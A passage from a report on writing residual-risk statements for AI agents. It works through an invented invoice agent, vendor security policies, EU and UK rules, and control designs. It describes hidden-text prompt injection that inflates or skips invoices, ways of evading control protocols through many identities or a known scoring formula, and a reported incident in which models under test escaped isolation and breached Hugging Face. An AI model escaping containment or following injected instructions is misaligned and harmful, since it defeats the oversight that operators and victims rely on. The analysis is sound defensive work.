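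The company could measure its approvers by sending them forged requests as a drill. If they caught all ten, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would still be about 26% (the 3/*n* shortcut gives a slightly higher figure for so few trials). To show that the rate is below 5%, they would have to catch about 60 in a row. With only a few real requests a week, the approvers would soon expect drills and might look more carefully than usual. Anthropic has the same difficulty with models that suspect a test.

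Account theft is even harder to measure from experience. To show that the yearly risk per account is below 2%, the company would need about 150 account-years without a theft, which would take 30 years with five approvers. The company will therefore have to use a theft rate from other organisations, whose sign-in controls may be better or worse than its own.

### Do invented probabilities create false precision?

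Critics of such calculations can object that the 20% and the 2% are guesses. The result, €34,800, looks more precise than those guesses justify. Someone who wants the project approved can also lower them until the total looks acceptable.

This is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but the company can still use ranges to decide what to fix first. Again with invented numbers:

| Threat | Low estimate | High estimate |
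|---|---|---|
| Forged requests, with a miss rate of 10% to 50% | €15,000 | €75,000 |
| Stolen approver accounts, with a yearly risk of 1% to 5% each and a €50,000 loss | €2,450 | €11,300 |

The low estimate for forged requests exceeds the high estimate for stolen accounts, so forged requests cost the company more at any rates within these ranges. Phoning each supplier would save at least €11,250 a year, before the cost of the calls, if it caught at least three-quarters of the forgeries the approver would miss. Perfect protection for the accounts would save at most €11,300 a year, so the calls are almost certainly the better first step if the two measures cost about the same.

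The ranking can change if an assumption outside the table is wrong. If a thief could use an account for three days and take €200,000, the high estimate for stolen accounts would rise to about €45,200 and the ranges would overlap. In that case, the company should find out how quickly it would notice a theft before choosing.

Some estimates of expected loss span too wide a range to be useful. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends 15 invoices with hidden instructions, and one success would cost €50,000. The expected loss is €1,000 at the 2.0% success rate measured for Opus 5 and €47,500 at the 95% that adaptive attackers reached against several older defences. Neither rate comes from a test of the invoice agent, and averaging them would be meaningless. The company can instead base its decision on the €50,000 daily bound. Having the monitor compare each payment with the order would prevent most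 of that loss whatever the success rate is.

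## What do published statements say, and what do standards and laws require?

A company that buys or downloads an agent has to learn from the supplier which attacks remain possible. Suppliers publish this information on help pages, in bug-reporting policies and in technical papers, often for readers other than the customer.

### Security pages from GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic

GitHub offers Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent separate from the Agentic Workflows that Noma tested. In June 2026, GitHub's page on the agent's risks listed six, each with mitigations, and did not describe any as unresolved. GitHub restricts the agent's internet access to prevent leaks of private code, but that would not stop an agent from publishing a private file on GitHub itself, as happened in Noma's test. To counter prompt injection, GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, before the agent reads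 an issue, but it does not remove visible instructions.

Some of the other measures do more to contain a hijacked agent. The agent never sees comments from users without write access, it can push code to only one branch, and a person has to review and merge its work. The user who asked for a pull request can't approve it, so where a repository requires approval, someone with one stolen account can't both request malicious code and approve it. A customer can work out the remaining risk from these details only by asking what each measure fails to stop.

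OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the equivalent page for the coding agent Codex, discloses more about the product's limits. On a developer's own machine, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with no network access unless the user turns it on. The user can limit that access to chosen domains. This leaves a gap for DNS rebinding, an attack in which the attacker's domain name points to a harmless public address when Codex checks it and to a machine inside the company's network when the connection opens. OpenAI gives administrators enough information to act on. It states that its check reduces this risk without eliminating it, explains what a complete fix would require, and advises customers who expect such attacks to add controls at a lower layer.

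Anthropic's *How we approach security* page for Claude Code became more precise during 2026. In August, it stated that in manual mode Claude Code could write only to the folder where it was started, unless the user gave explicit permission. By 24 November, the page added that this boundary is a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. The August version also advised users to block download commands such as "curl" entirely with a deny list. The November version warns that a deny rule matches a command only as written, so a rule against "curl" would not catch a Python program that makes the same download. If the controls worked the same way in August, customers who relied on the earlier version expected more protection than they had.

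The August page also made users responsible for reviewing code and commands before approving them, although Anthropic's own experiment, published that month, had shown that testers missed most dangerous commands.

Users can also learn from a trust prompt what they are agreeing to. Snowflake's *Security* page for its CoCo Desktop agent lists what stays disabled until the user trusts a workspace, including file access, outside tool servers and the project's own instructions to the agent. In the GhostApproval dispute, Anthropic argued that harm from a trusted folder was outside its threat model. The company's November page mentions Claude Code's trust dialog but not this exclusion.

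### Residual risks in two technical designs

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, gives the remaining risks a section of their own. The protocol, ACP, checks an agent's identity, permissions and recent history before an action runs. Fernandez declares five things that it cannot resolve:

- theft of an institution's root key from the hardware that holds it
- collusion between institutions, which ACP can trace but not prevent
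- implementations that break the protocol's rules
- a false key at setup, or a revocation service that is unavailable
- threats inside the model's reasoning, including prompt injection

The list of declared residual risks is specific, but it omits attacks spread over many identities, which Fernandez measured and discusses alongside the experiments. In one test, an agent made 500 transfer requests, each valid by itself, and ACP let only two go ahead without escalation. But each agent identity has its own allowance. In a test with *N* coordinated agents, ACP approved exactly 2*N* requests, so an attacker with 1,000 identities could expect 2,000 approvals.

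Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes controls for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The design assumes that the attacker has full control of the agent. Podala Narasimha names five risks that are reduced but not eliminated:

- harmful actions that the policy permits
- misleading summaries and subtly harmful code changes
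- leaks through the connection to the model provider
- flaws in the isolation software and the policy engines
- policies in different tools that stop matching one another

For the misleading summaries and code changes, Podala Narasimha writes that "review quality, not infrastructure, is the control", which at least tells operators that people still have to review them well. The paper's list of residual risks omits stolen accounts. The design trusts the identity provider, so a thief who signs in as the on-call engineer could approve a change to a live system. The paper states this trust assumption several sections earlier, in its threat model. It reports no measured attack rates and leaves it to future work to test whether each layer can stop an attack by itself.

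A short list of the failures a setup defends against can also show what it leaves out. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* names three: an agent that reads a password file to save its user a step, an opportunistic injection in an incoming security report, and an agent that inherits secret keys from the program that started it. A company worried about a patient attacker who studies its particular agent can see that the list doesn't include that threat.

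### OpenCode's and OpenClaw's policies for bug reports

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that runs on the developer's own computer. Its vulnerability-reporting policy, *Security*, states that the project does not sandbox the agent. The policy describes the permission prompts as a "UX feature" that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing, and advises anyone who needs isolation to run OpenCode inside a container.

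The policy excludes five kinds of report. The table gives the reason for each and a case that the reason doesn't fit.

| Excluded | Reason given | Where the reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenCode's server after the user has switched it on | The user asked for that access | Another program reaches a server that the user left without a password |
| Escapes from the sandbox | The permission prompts are not a sandbox | The user believes that they are |
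| What the model provider does with data | The provider's own policies apply | The agent sends a secret file that the user never meant to share |
| The behaviour of outside tool servers | The user chose them, and they lie outside the project's trust boundary | The server changes after the user chose it |
| Malicious configuration files | Users control their own configuration | The file arrives with someone else's project |

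OpenCode's exclusion for the server applies only when the user chooses to run it. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* records that before version 1.0.216, OpenCode started an unauthenticated server automatically. Any program on the computer, or any website, could use it to run shell commands. The project treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it because users had not asked for the server.

The same reasoning should apply to configuration files, because a developer who downloads a stranger's project hasn't chosen what its configuration contains. One developer reported that version 1.1.25 would run a command named in such a file. The maintainers replied that their threat model did not cover this. An agent can prevent it by asking for approval first, as Claude Code does before it uses the tool servers listed in a project's configuration file.

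In March 2026, the policy for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, assumed a single trusted operator. Every plugin the operator installed became part of the trusted base, so a plugin that read files or ran commands was behaving as expected. Researchers had to show that something got past a boundary, such as an allowlist, and not merely that an installed plugin was malicious. The policy also excluded exposure to the public internet and any use the documentation advised against.

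### Warning users, filtering reports and accepting risk

Texts like these mix three purposes. A warning describes what users should guard against, so they need to see it before they give the agent access. A filter sets out for researchers which reports the maintainers will reject, so its categories must be precise. An acceptance records that someone with the authority to accept a risk has done so, for a particular system and usually for a limited time.

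None of the statements above records a decision to accept the risk. A supplier could not accept it for a customer, because the customer bears the loss. When OpenCode's maintainers reject a report about a configuration file, they decide how to spend their own time. A company whose secrets could be stolen through that file has not decided whether to accept the risk, and may not know that it has that decision to make.

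Maintainers use "not a vulnerability" to tell researchers how they will classify a report, but a user may take it to mean that nothing can go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing security guidance for each group based on the parts of the system that group controls. By that standard, the sentence about OpenCode's missing sandbox should appear both in the policy for researchers and on the screen developers see when they first start the program.

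### Do out-of-scope lists shift the cost to users?

Maintainers need to limit the security reports they handle. OpenCode's maintainers receive more AI-generated reports than they can review, and they ban anyone who submits one. The project behind curl, a widely used data transfer program, relies more on explanation. Its disclosure policy lists sixteen categories of problem that it does not treat as security issues and gives a paragraph of reasoning for each. One category is attacks that require tricking a user into running a crafted curl command. According to the policy, an attacker who can do that could just as well trick the user into running a command that deletes their files.

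Such a list can save work before anyone sends a report. In 2026, AI tools that scanned curl's code read the policy and used it to classify their findings. One tool wrote a 150,000-line configuration file that made curl crash. It filed the crash as an ordinary bug because an attacker would first have to get a user to run curl with that file. The maintainers could still fix the bug, and nobody had to reject a security report.

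The reasoning also shows where a rule stops applying. The argument about crafted commands works for curl because curl does what its user types. The same argument would be weak for an agent, because prompt injection can make an agent run a command without anyone tricking the user.

An argument against these lists is that the people who bear the risk rarely see them. A developer who installs OpenCode has no reason to open a policy about bug reports. If the maintainers reject a report, they usually won't publish a security advisory, so the tools companies use to check software for known flaws may never flag the problem. One user therefore asked OpenCode's maintainers to make the agent request permission by default before it edits files or runs commands, and to explain its access on a first-run screen. The lack of isolation is also at least partly a choice, since ugoenyioha/opencode's *Security*,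 the policy of a modified version of the project, describes an optional sandbox.

Excluding a threat is easiest to defend when the product could not reasonably prevent the harm. For example, Chrome's security team excludes attackers who can already run programs as the user, because a browser can't protect itself from the operating system. Where the product could prevent the harm but doesn't, the maintainers owe users a warning when they grant access. OpenCode's exclusion of malicious configuration files is hard to justify on either ground. Its plain admission that it has no sandbox is much better, and would be better still if users saw it when they started the program.

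### NIST SP 800-37 and the official who accepts the risk

US federal agencies have a procedure for accepting residual risk, a step that published statements lack. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) has seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. In the authorisation step, the agency decides whether to run a particular system, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation checks whether a product meets its security claims.

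A senior manager called the authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official receives the security and privacy plans, the assessment results and a list of weaknesses that still need work. Staff can prepare all of this, but the official cannot delegate the decision. The official can authorise the system, attach conditions and an end date, or refuse.

The agency lists the weaknesses it intends to correct in a plan of action and milestones, with tasks, resources and dates for each. A weakness that the official accepts as residual risk needs no entry in that plan, although it stays in the assessment report. It therefore has no deadline, and only the monitoring step is likely to bring it back to the official's attention.

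The invoice company could apply this distinction. Its finance director might accept, for the next three months, the risk that a dishonest supplier inflates an invoice, and add the missing comparison between payments and orders to the plan with a completion date. By signing, she would accept a possible loss of up to €50,000 a day.

The framework applies to federal information systems, including those that contractors run for an agency, whether or not they contain an AI agent. Private companies can choose to follow it. Its text predates agents built on language models, and NIST has been working to address that. In August 2025, it proposed versions of its standard security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents.

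### Articles 9 and 13 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. Providers have to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the ones they cannot eliminate, and inform the organisations that deploy the system. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no threshold for acceptability and does not specify which person must make the judgement.

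The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A false invoice that costs a company €50,000 would normally fall outside it.

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that testing has established, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions must also describe circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including those arising from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act lists software for filtering job applications as a high-risk use, and David C's example of prompt injection was hidden text in a CV. The provider of an agent that screens CVs could therefore hardly leave that attack out of the instructions.

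These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed date as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

### Annex II of the Cyber Resilience Act

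Most coding agents are not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but many will fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products that connect to a device or network, whatever people use them for. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers have to supply each product with the information listed in Annex II. This includes any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, in intended use or under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

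A manufacturer therefore can't meet this duty just by declaring a use out of scope. If people can be expected to put an agent on the public internet against the documentation's advice, the information for users must cover that risk. This information must also be clear and easy to understand, so a policy written for security researchers is a poor place for it.

The Act defines a significant cybersecurity risk as one with a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact, but it sets no threshold for "high". A manufacturer could cite a low attack success rate in tests to argue that an incident is unlikely, and a regulator could reply that real attackers are more persistent. The outcome may depend on how the manufacturer tested its agent.

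Free software that volunteers share outside any commercial activity is exempt from the Act. Signs of commercial activity can include charging a price or intending to earn money from connected services. A service that runs only on a website generally falls outside the Act. The manufacturer's cloud service for an installed program is part of the product if the program needs it to perform one of its functions.

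The table applies both laws to five agents.

| Agent | AI Act, Articles 9 and 13 | Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent, built by a company for its own use | No | No, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone |
| An installed program, sold to employers, that ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| A commercial coding agent that runs on the developer's computer | Not in ordinary use | Yes |
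| A free coding agent with no commercial activity behind it | Not in ordinary use | No |
| An agent available only through a website | Only if the use is high-risk | Generally no |

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must notify the authorities of any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a manufacturer probably still has to report an actively exploited weakness that it has listed as out of scope.

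### British guidance on threats that developers cannot fix

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to requiring a statement of residual risk for every AI system, although it is voluntary. Under the code, developers who find a security threat they can't resolve should tell the organisations that operate the system, and those organisations should tell end users. Each notice should describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do about it. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code.

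Prompt injection is the obvious example of such a threat. In December 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre published a post in which David C doubted that anyone will ever fix it completely. The post is not binding, but after a warning from a national cyber agency, a supplier whose agent reads text from outside sources would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

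## What should a residual-risk statement contain?

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European Standard that followed the technical specification, keeps the British code's rule that developers and operators pass on threats they can't resolve. But it only recommends that the notice describe the risks, their impacts and what to do about them. A developer could therefore conform with a single sentence such as "prompt injection remains possible", which is true of almost every agent and so doesn't help a company decide whether to run a particular one.

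To make that decision, a company has to know what could go wrong in its own system, how much it could cost and who would have to respond.

### The elements and who requires them

| Element | Reason | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| The system and version covered | A test of one version may be a poor guide to the next | The Common Criteria and NIST's SP 800-37, which each concern a particular product or system |
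| The guarantee, in one conditional sentence | The reader sees the promise and its conditions together | Nobody; the Common Criteria require objectives and assumptions, but not a single sentence |
| The assumptions | The guarantee may fail if one of them is false | The Common Criteria |
| An owner and a check for each assumption | Someone has to notice when it stops being true | Nobody |
| Each open risk, with its cause, an example and the worst harm | The reader can judge whether the risk applies and how serious it is | In part, Article 13 of the AI Act and Annex II of the Cyber Resilience Act; ETSI recommends describing impacts |
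| What still limits each open risk, how someone would notice it and who must act | The reader can prepare a response | Nobody; ETSI recommends suggesting actions to address or monitor the threat |
| The evidence, with its date | The reader can see what the claims rest on and how old it is | In part, Article 13 and SP 800-37 |
| The person who accepts the risk | One person answers for the decision | SP 800-37 |
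| The events that force a revision | An old statement can otherwise pass for a current one | In part, ETSI, which requires new threat modelling when a setting changes |

The elements marked "nobody" are this report's proposals, as is combining all nine in one document. The invoice company has no legal duty to write any of it.

A residual-risk entry should name each setting that contributes to the risk, so that a maintainer can see which one to change. Open risks often come from a combination of settings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents a framework for governing agents, lists risks from two or more interacting capabilities among the common residual risks, and GitLost was one of these.

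GitHub Next's short account of the filter's limits gives a cause, an example (the maintainer's stolen account) and the layers that still limit the damage. It omits the worst harm that could result, how a maintainer would notice the problem and who should respond, which an entry also needs.

The lack of detection is the most serious of these gaps. Each run's summary counts what the filter removed for each user. A comment from a maintainer's stolen account passes the filter and is not counted, so a maintainer who relied on the summary would see nothing unusual.

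An assumption can also need a full entry. The company assumes that nobody but the approver uses an approver's account. If that is false, the company could lose as much per day as it would to a forged letter. The head of IT owns that assumption, but the finance director still has to know what its failure would cost.

### Three vague sentences and their replacements

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a test for whether a sentence about an agent is precise enough to check. It has to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

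- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the matter, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao applies this to an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim covers all emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sent it. Three systems keep separate logs relevant to the claim: the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway, which records deliveries.

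The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The evidence contradicts the claim if the approval log is complete and at least one email lacks a valid approval. It supports the claim only if it covers every email in March and each one meets the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In Zhao's example, one email is backed only by a click in the agent's chat window, and the complete approval log has no approval covering it, so the evidence contradicts the claim.

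The same method works on sentences that the invoice company might write. The dates and results in the table are invented.

| Vague sentence | Testable version | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Users should exercise caution when approving requests." | "Before approving a new bank account, the approver phones the supplier on the number already on file and notes the time. The monitor does not check this." | Compare each new account with the phone company's record of calls |
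| "A person approves every change to the supplier list." | "Since 1 December 2026, every account added to the list has matched an earlier approval that names its account number and comes from one of the five approvers' user accounts." | Compare the database's change log with the log of approvals |
| "The agent is well protected against prompt injection." | "In November 2026, testers sent agent 3.2 300 emails with hidden instructions. Six led it to request a payment to an unlisted account, and the monitor refused all six. The testers used published attacks and did not adapt them." | Repeat the test with the same emails and the same version |

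A phone call leaves a record that the approver doesn't write, whereas no record can show whether she was cautious. She also learns from the replacement statement that the software won't detect a skipped call. The phone company's record still can't show what she asked or whether she understood the answer.

The second replacement is narrower than the original. It leaves out removals from the list, and also the approver's judgement, because no log can show that she judged well. A company may dislike publishing the narrower sentence, but it could not have proved the original.

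In the third row, the replacement treats the model and the monitor separately. The model followed 2% of the hidden instructions, but the testers did not adapt their attacks, so a determined attacker would probably raise that figure. The six refusals would be weak evidence for a probabilistic filter, but they are stronger evidence for the monitor because it compares the account with the list in the same way every time.

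### The complete statement for the invoice agent

The statement below assumes the company has added some inexpensive checks to the four rules in its policy. The name, dates and test results are invented, and the losses follow from the €50,000 daily limit.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Invoice agent 3.2 with payment policy 7, as of 1 December 2026. |
| Guarantee | Whatever text the agent reads, it can pay only bank accounts that one of the five approvers has added to the supplier list, and at most €50,000 per calendar day, as long as assumptions 1 to 4 hold. The guarantee does not cover whether an account is genuine or an amount correct. |
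| Assumption 1 | Nobody can alter the monitor. Owner: head of IT. Check: every morning, IT requests a €1 payment to an unlisted account, and the monitor must refuse it. |
| Assumption 2 | No payment reaches the bank by another route. Owner: head of IT. Check: every morning, an accountant compares the bank's record with the monitor's. |
| Assumption 3 | Nobody edits the supplier list outside the approval process. Owner: the database administrator's manager. Check: every Friday, she compares the list with the approvals. |
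| Assumption 4 | Each approval comes from the employee whose account it carries. Owner: head of IT. Check: every approval triggers a text message to that employee's phone. |
| Compromised account | A thief who controls an approver's account can add a false bank account, for example after she types her password into a fake sign-in page. The company could lose €50,000 a day, or €200,000 if discovery takes three days. Only the daily limit still holds. The text message should reveal the theft. The approver must call IT, which disables her account and ends its sessions. Finance removes the false bank account. |
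| Approved malicious content | A forged request can deceive a genuine approver, for example a letter on a supplier's letterhead that announces a new bank account. The company could lose €50,000 a day, or €1.55 million if discovery takes 30 days. Only the daily limit still holds. No automatic check detects this. The company would learn of it from the supplier's complaint or the monthly comparison of payments with orders. The approver must phone the supplier on the number already on file before approving. |
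| Inflated invoice | A listed supplier can use hidden text to turn a bill for €8,400 into one for €50,000. The company could lose €1.55 million if discovery takes 30 days. Only the daily limit still holds. The monthly comparison should reveal it. The head of IT must add an order check to the monitor by 15 February 2027. |
| Ignored invoices | Hidden text can make the agent skip genuine invoices. At worst, suppliers stop delivering. An alert lists invoices unpaid after seven days, and a clerk then requests payment through the monitor. |
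| Evidence | November 2026: of 300 emails with published attacks, six led to forbidden payment requests, and the monitor refused all six. October 2026: approvers missed two of ten forged requests in a drill, so their true miss rate could be as high as 51%. No test covers stolen accounts. |
| Accepted by | Ines Moreau, finance director, until 1 March 2027. |
| Revision | On 1 March 2027, or sooner after a loss, a failed check, or a change to the model, tools, policy or approvers. If a check fails, the head of IT stops the agent until the cause is known. |

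The guarantee doesn't promise that the money reaches only real suppliers, because the drill contradicts the assumption that approvers always judge correctly.

Stolen accounts and forged letters have separate entries because the company would notice them in different ways. The daily limit is the same for both, but an approver who receives a text about an approval she never gave knows at once that something is wrong. The same text would seem normal to an approver who believed a forged letter. A single "payment fraud" entry would have to use one detection time for both, and would probably understate the loss from forged letters. The responses also differ, because disabling an honest approver's account would not stop a forger.

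### The short version for users

Few employees will read a document of that length, and most of it concerns decisions that other people make. The people who approve new accounts could see this on the approval screen:

> Phone the supplier before you approve a new bank account. Use the number in our records, not the one in the message. The system cannot recognise a forged letter, and it will pay up to €50,000 a day to an account you approve. If you get a text about an approval you did not give, call IT immediately.

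The employees who wait for the agent to pay their suppliers need a different notice:

> The agent can miss an invoice by mistake, and a hidden instruction in an email can make it skip one. It's worth checking that urgent payments have gone out.

Both notices leave out the assumptions and evidence because the reader can't act on them. They keep the €50,000 figure because an approver who knows what a mistake could cost has a reason to make the call.

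### When the statement goes out of date

A test report can be authentic and still be of no use, because the system has changed since the test. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this a formal rule. If *e* is a piece of evidence and *Xₜ* is the state of the system and its surroundings at time *t*, then

*e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)*

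Suppose the company replaces the agent's model in January. The November report on the 300 emails is still an accurate record of that test, but it no longer applies to the agent. The comparison between the account and the list still works because it doesn't depend on the model. So the company has to repeat the injection test but doesn't have to rewrite the guarantee. Shajari similarly limits the work by recording which claims depend on which evidence and conditions, and re-examining only the claims that a change affects.

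The obvious triggers are changes to the agent, such as a new model, prompt, tool or configuration. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat their threat modelling when a setting is new or updated, and recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new version. Software can detect some of these changes automatically. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway stores a hash of each outside tool's description and, if the description changes, blocks the tool until someone has reviewed it.

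Evidence can also stop applying when the agent and its permissions haven't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owner tested in a calm market. When a severe disruption hits, those test results no longer justify letting it trade alone. The same would happen to the invoice company's drill results if the company bought a competitor and received 400 requests to change bank details in a month. The drill measured approvers who see a few requests a week, and busier approvers would probably miss more forgeries.

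Shajari also proposes that an agent's authority shrink automatically when the evidence behind it lapses. The invoice company could do this by having the monitor cut the daily limit to €10,000 on 1 March 2027 unless the finance director has signed a new statement. The lower limit would soon bring complaints from suppliers, making the expiry date harder to ignore than one that changes nothing.

A cut to an agent's authority must also apply to actions that are already waiting. In Shajari's scheme, each decision records the current version number of the agent's authority. If an order is approved under version 41 and the limit is lowered while the order is queued, the component that executes orders detects that version 42 is now in force and returns the order for a new decision. Without that check, the agent's queued orders could still use the old limit. Shajari tested the scheme only in simulated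 trading, so support for it comes more from reasoning than from evidence.

### Isolation that failed during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but OpenAI resumed the tests in July before it understood what this access meant for containment.

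"Agents under test cannot reach the internet" is an assumption of the same kind as the four in the invoice company's statement. It had been false for weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and some people at OpenAI had seen signs of that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. An assumption therefore needs a check, and the result has to reach someone who can stop the system. For this reason, the invoice statement makes the head of IT responsible for the assumption about the monitor and for stopping the agent if the check fails.

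A good check tests for the outcome the assumption rules out. A record of outgoing connections might reveal an agent that has found a way around the internet block, whereas confirming that the block is switched on would not. Likewise, the invoice company could confirm that the agent's settings allow no other route to the bank, but the daily comparison with the bank's record would also reveal a route nobody knew about.

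The record should come from a system that the agent and its operators can't alter. Zhao proves, for a simple model of an audit, that no sound rule can confirm a claim about every action if it uses only records that the audited party writes. If that party omits a violation, the records look the same as if it had never happened. Signing the log doesn't solve this, because a signature protects only the entries that are there. Zhao cites a preprint in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of itself. Checking that log revealed none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

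A lack of refusals can also be misleading. Fernandez shows that a system can comply with every rule without ever applying its limits, because an earlier step removes every request that would test them. If the invoice monitor has refused nothing for a month, there may have been no attacks, or the monitor may have stopped checking. The €1 test payment shows every morning whether the monitor is still checking, but only for requests of that kind. To test the daily limit, IT would also have to send a request that exceeds it.

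### Does a published list of limits help attackers?

Some evidence suggests that knowing a defence's design can help an attacker. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. In one of Fernandez's experiments, an attacker who knew the complete scoring formula kept every request within the rules and so never triggered the protocol's limits.

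But both attackers knew in detail how the control worked, and a useful warning reveals much less than that. A forger can think of sending a letter without reading the company's statement. Keeping the risk secret mostly affects the people who could help prevent it, such as a supplier who would have reported a missing payment sooner. Secrecy wouldn't have protected MELON either, since most attacks succeeded even without knowledge of its design.

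The company can write a public version of the statement for suppliers and anyone else who deals with the agent, and restrict the full version to the finance director, the owners of the assumptions and the auditors.

| Subject | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| New bank accounts | We phone you on the number in our records before we pay a new account | The five approvers' names, and their miss rate in the drill |
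| Payment limit | We limit daily payments | €50,000 per calendar day |
| Detection | Tell us if a payment is more than seven days late | A forged account could stay on the list for 30 days |
| Inflated invoices | We compare payments with orders and recover overpayments | The monitor has no order check until 15 February 2027 |

The public version can leave out figures, names and gaps in detection, but it should keep every risk that its readers could help reduce. Forgers who read the promise to phone suppliers before changing their accounts will learn that a letter alone won't be enough, and a few may target suppliers' phone lines as a result. But honest suppliers will also have a reason to be suspicious if the company changes an account without calling, which seems worth the added risk.

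A company that sells an agent has a harder choice, because its customers need the restricted details to run the agent safely, and one of them may be an attacker. The company can share those details under a confidentiality agreement. Zhao advises buyers to ask which record the agent doesn't write, and whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain it. If a supplier refuses to disclose even this, the buyer can't judge the risk they are being asked to accept.

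The case for delaying publication is clearest for unfixed flaws. If a supplier is about to release a fix and customers can do nothing in the meantime, publishing early mainly helps attackers. But the supplier should tell customers about the flaw before the fix is ready if they can protect themselves, for instance by removing a token's access to private files.

### Does a long list excuse weak controls?

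A company can also use a statement as a substitute for security. Writing "a listed supplier may inflate an invoice" takes a minute, while adding the order check to the monitor may take weeks. A careless company could defend this choice by quoting ETSI, which lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk and notes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls.

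*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* says that an organisation must add further measures if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. That works only if someone makes the judgement, and a vague list of risks makes it easy to avoid. A finance director might sign "some risk of overpayment remains", but she is much less likely to accept a possible loss of €1.55 million without asking how to reduce it. If an accountant compared payments with orders weekly instead of monthly, the most a dishonest supplier could take before the next comparison would fall to €400,000. This would take a few hours of work a week and no new software.

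The expiry date helps too, but only if renewal requires more than a signature. When the acceptance expires on 1 March, the head of IT should have to show that the order check is working or explain why it isn't. If they give the same explanation a second time, the decision should go to someone more senior than the finance director. No standard includes this step, but without it, quarterly renewals can make a temporary acceptance permanent.

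Readers can miss a serious weakness in a long list if it appears among forty minor ones. Sorting the risks by the worst harm each could cause makes this less likely, as does using an appendix for risks that require no action. The number of risks listed is a poor measure of security by itself, because a supplier can shorten its list by not looking for problems.
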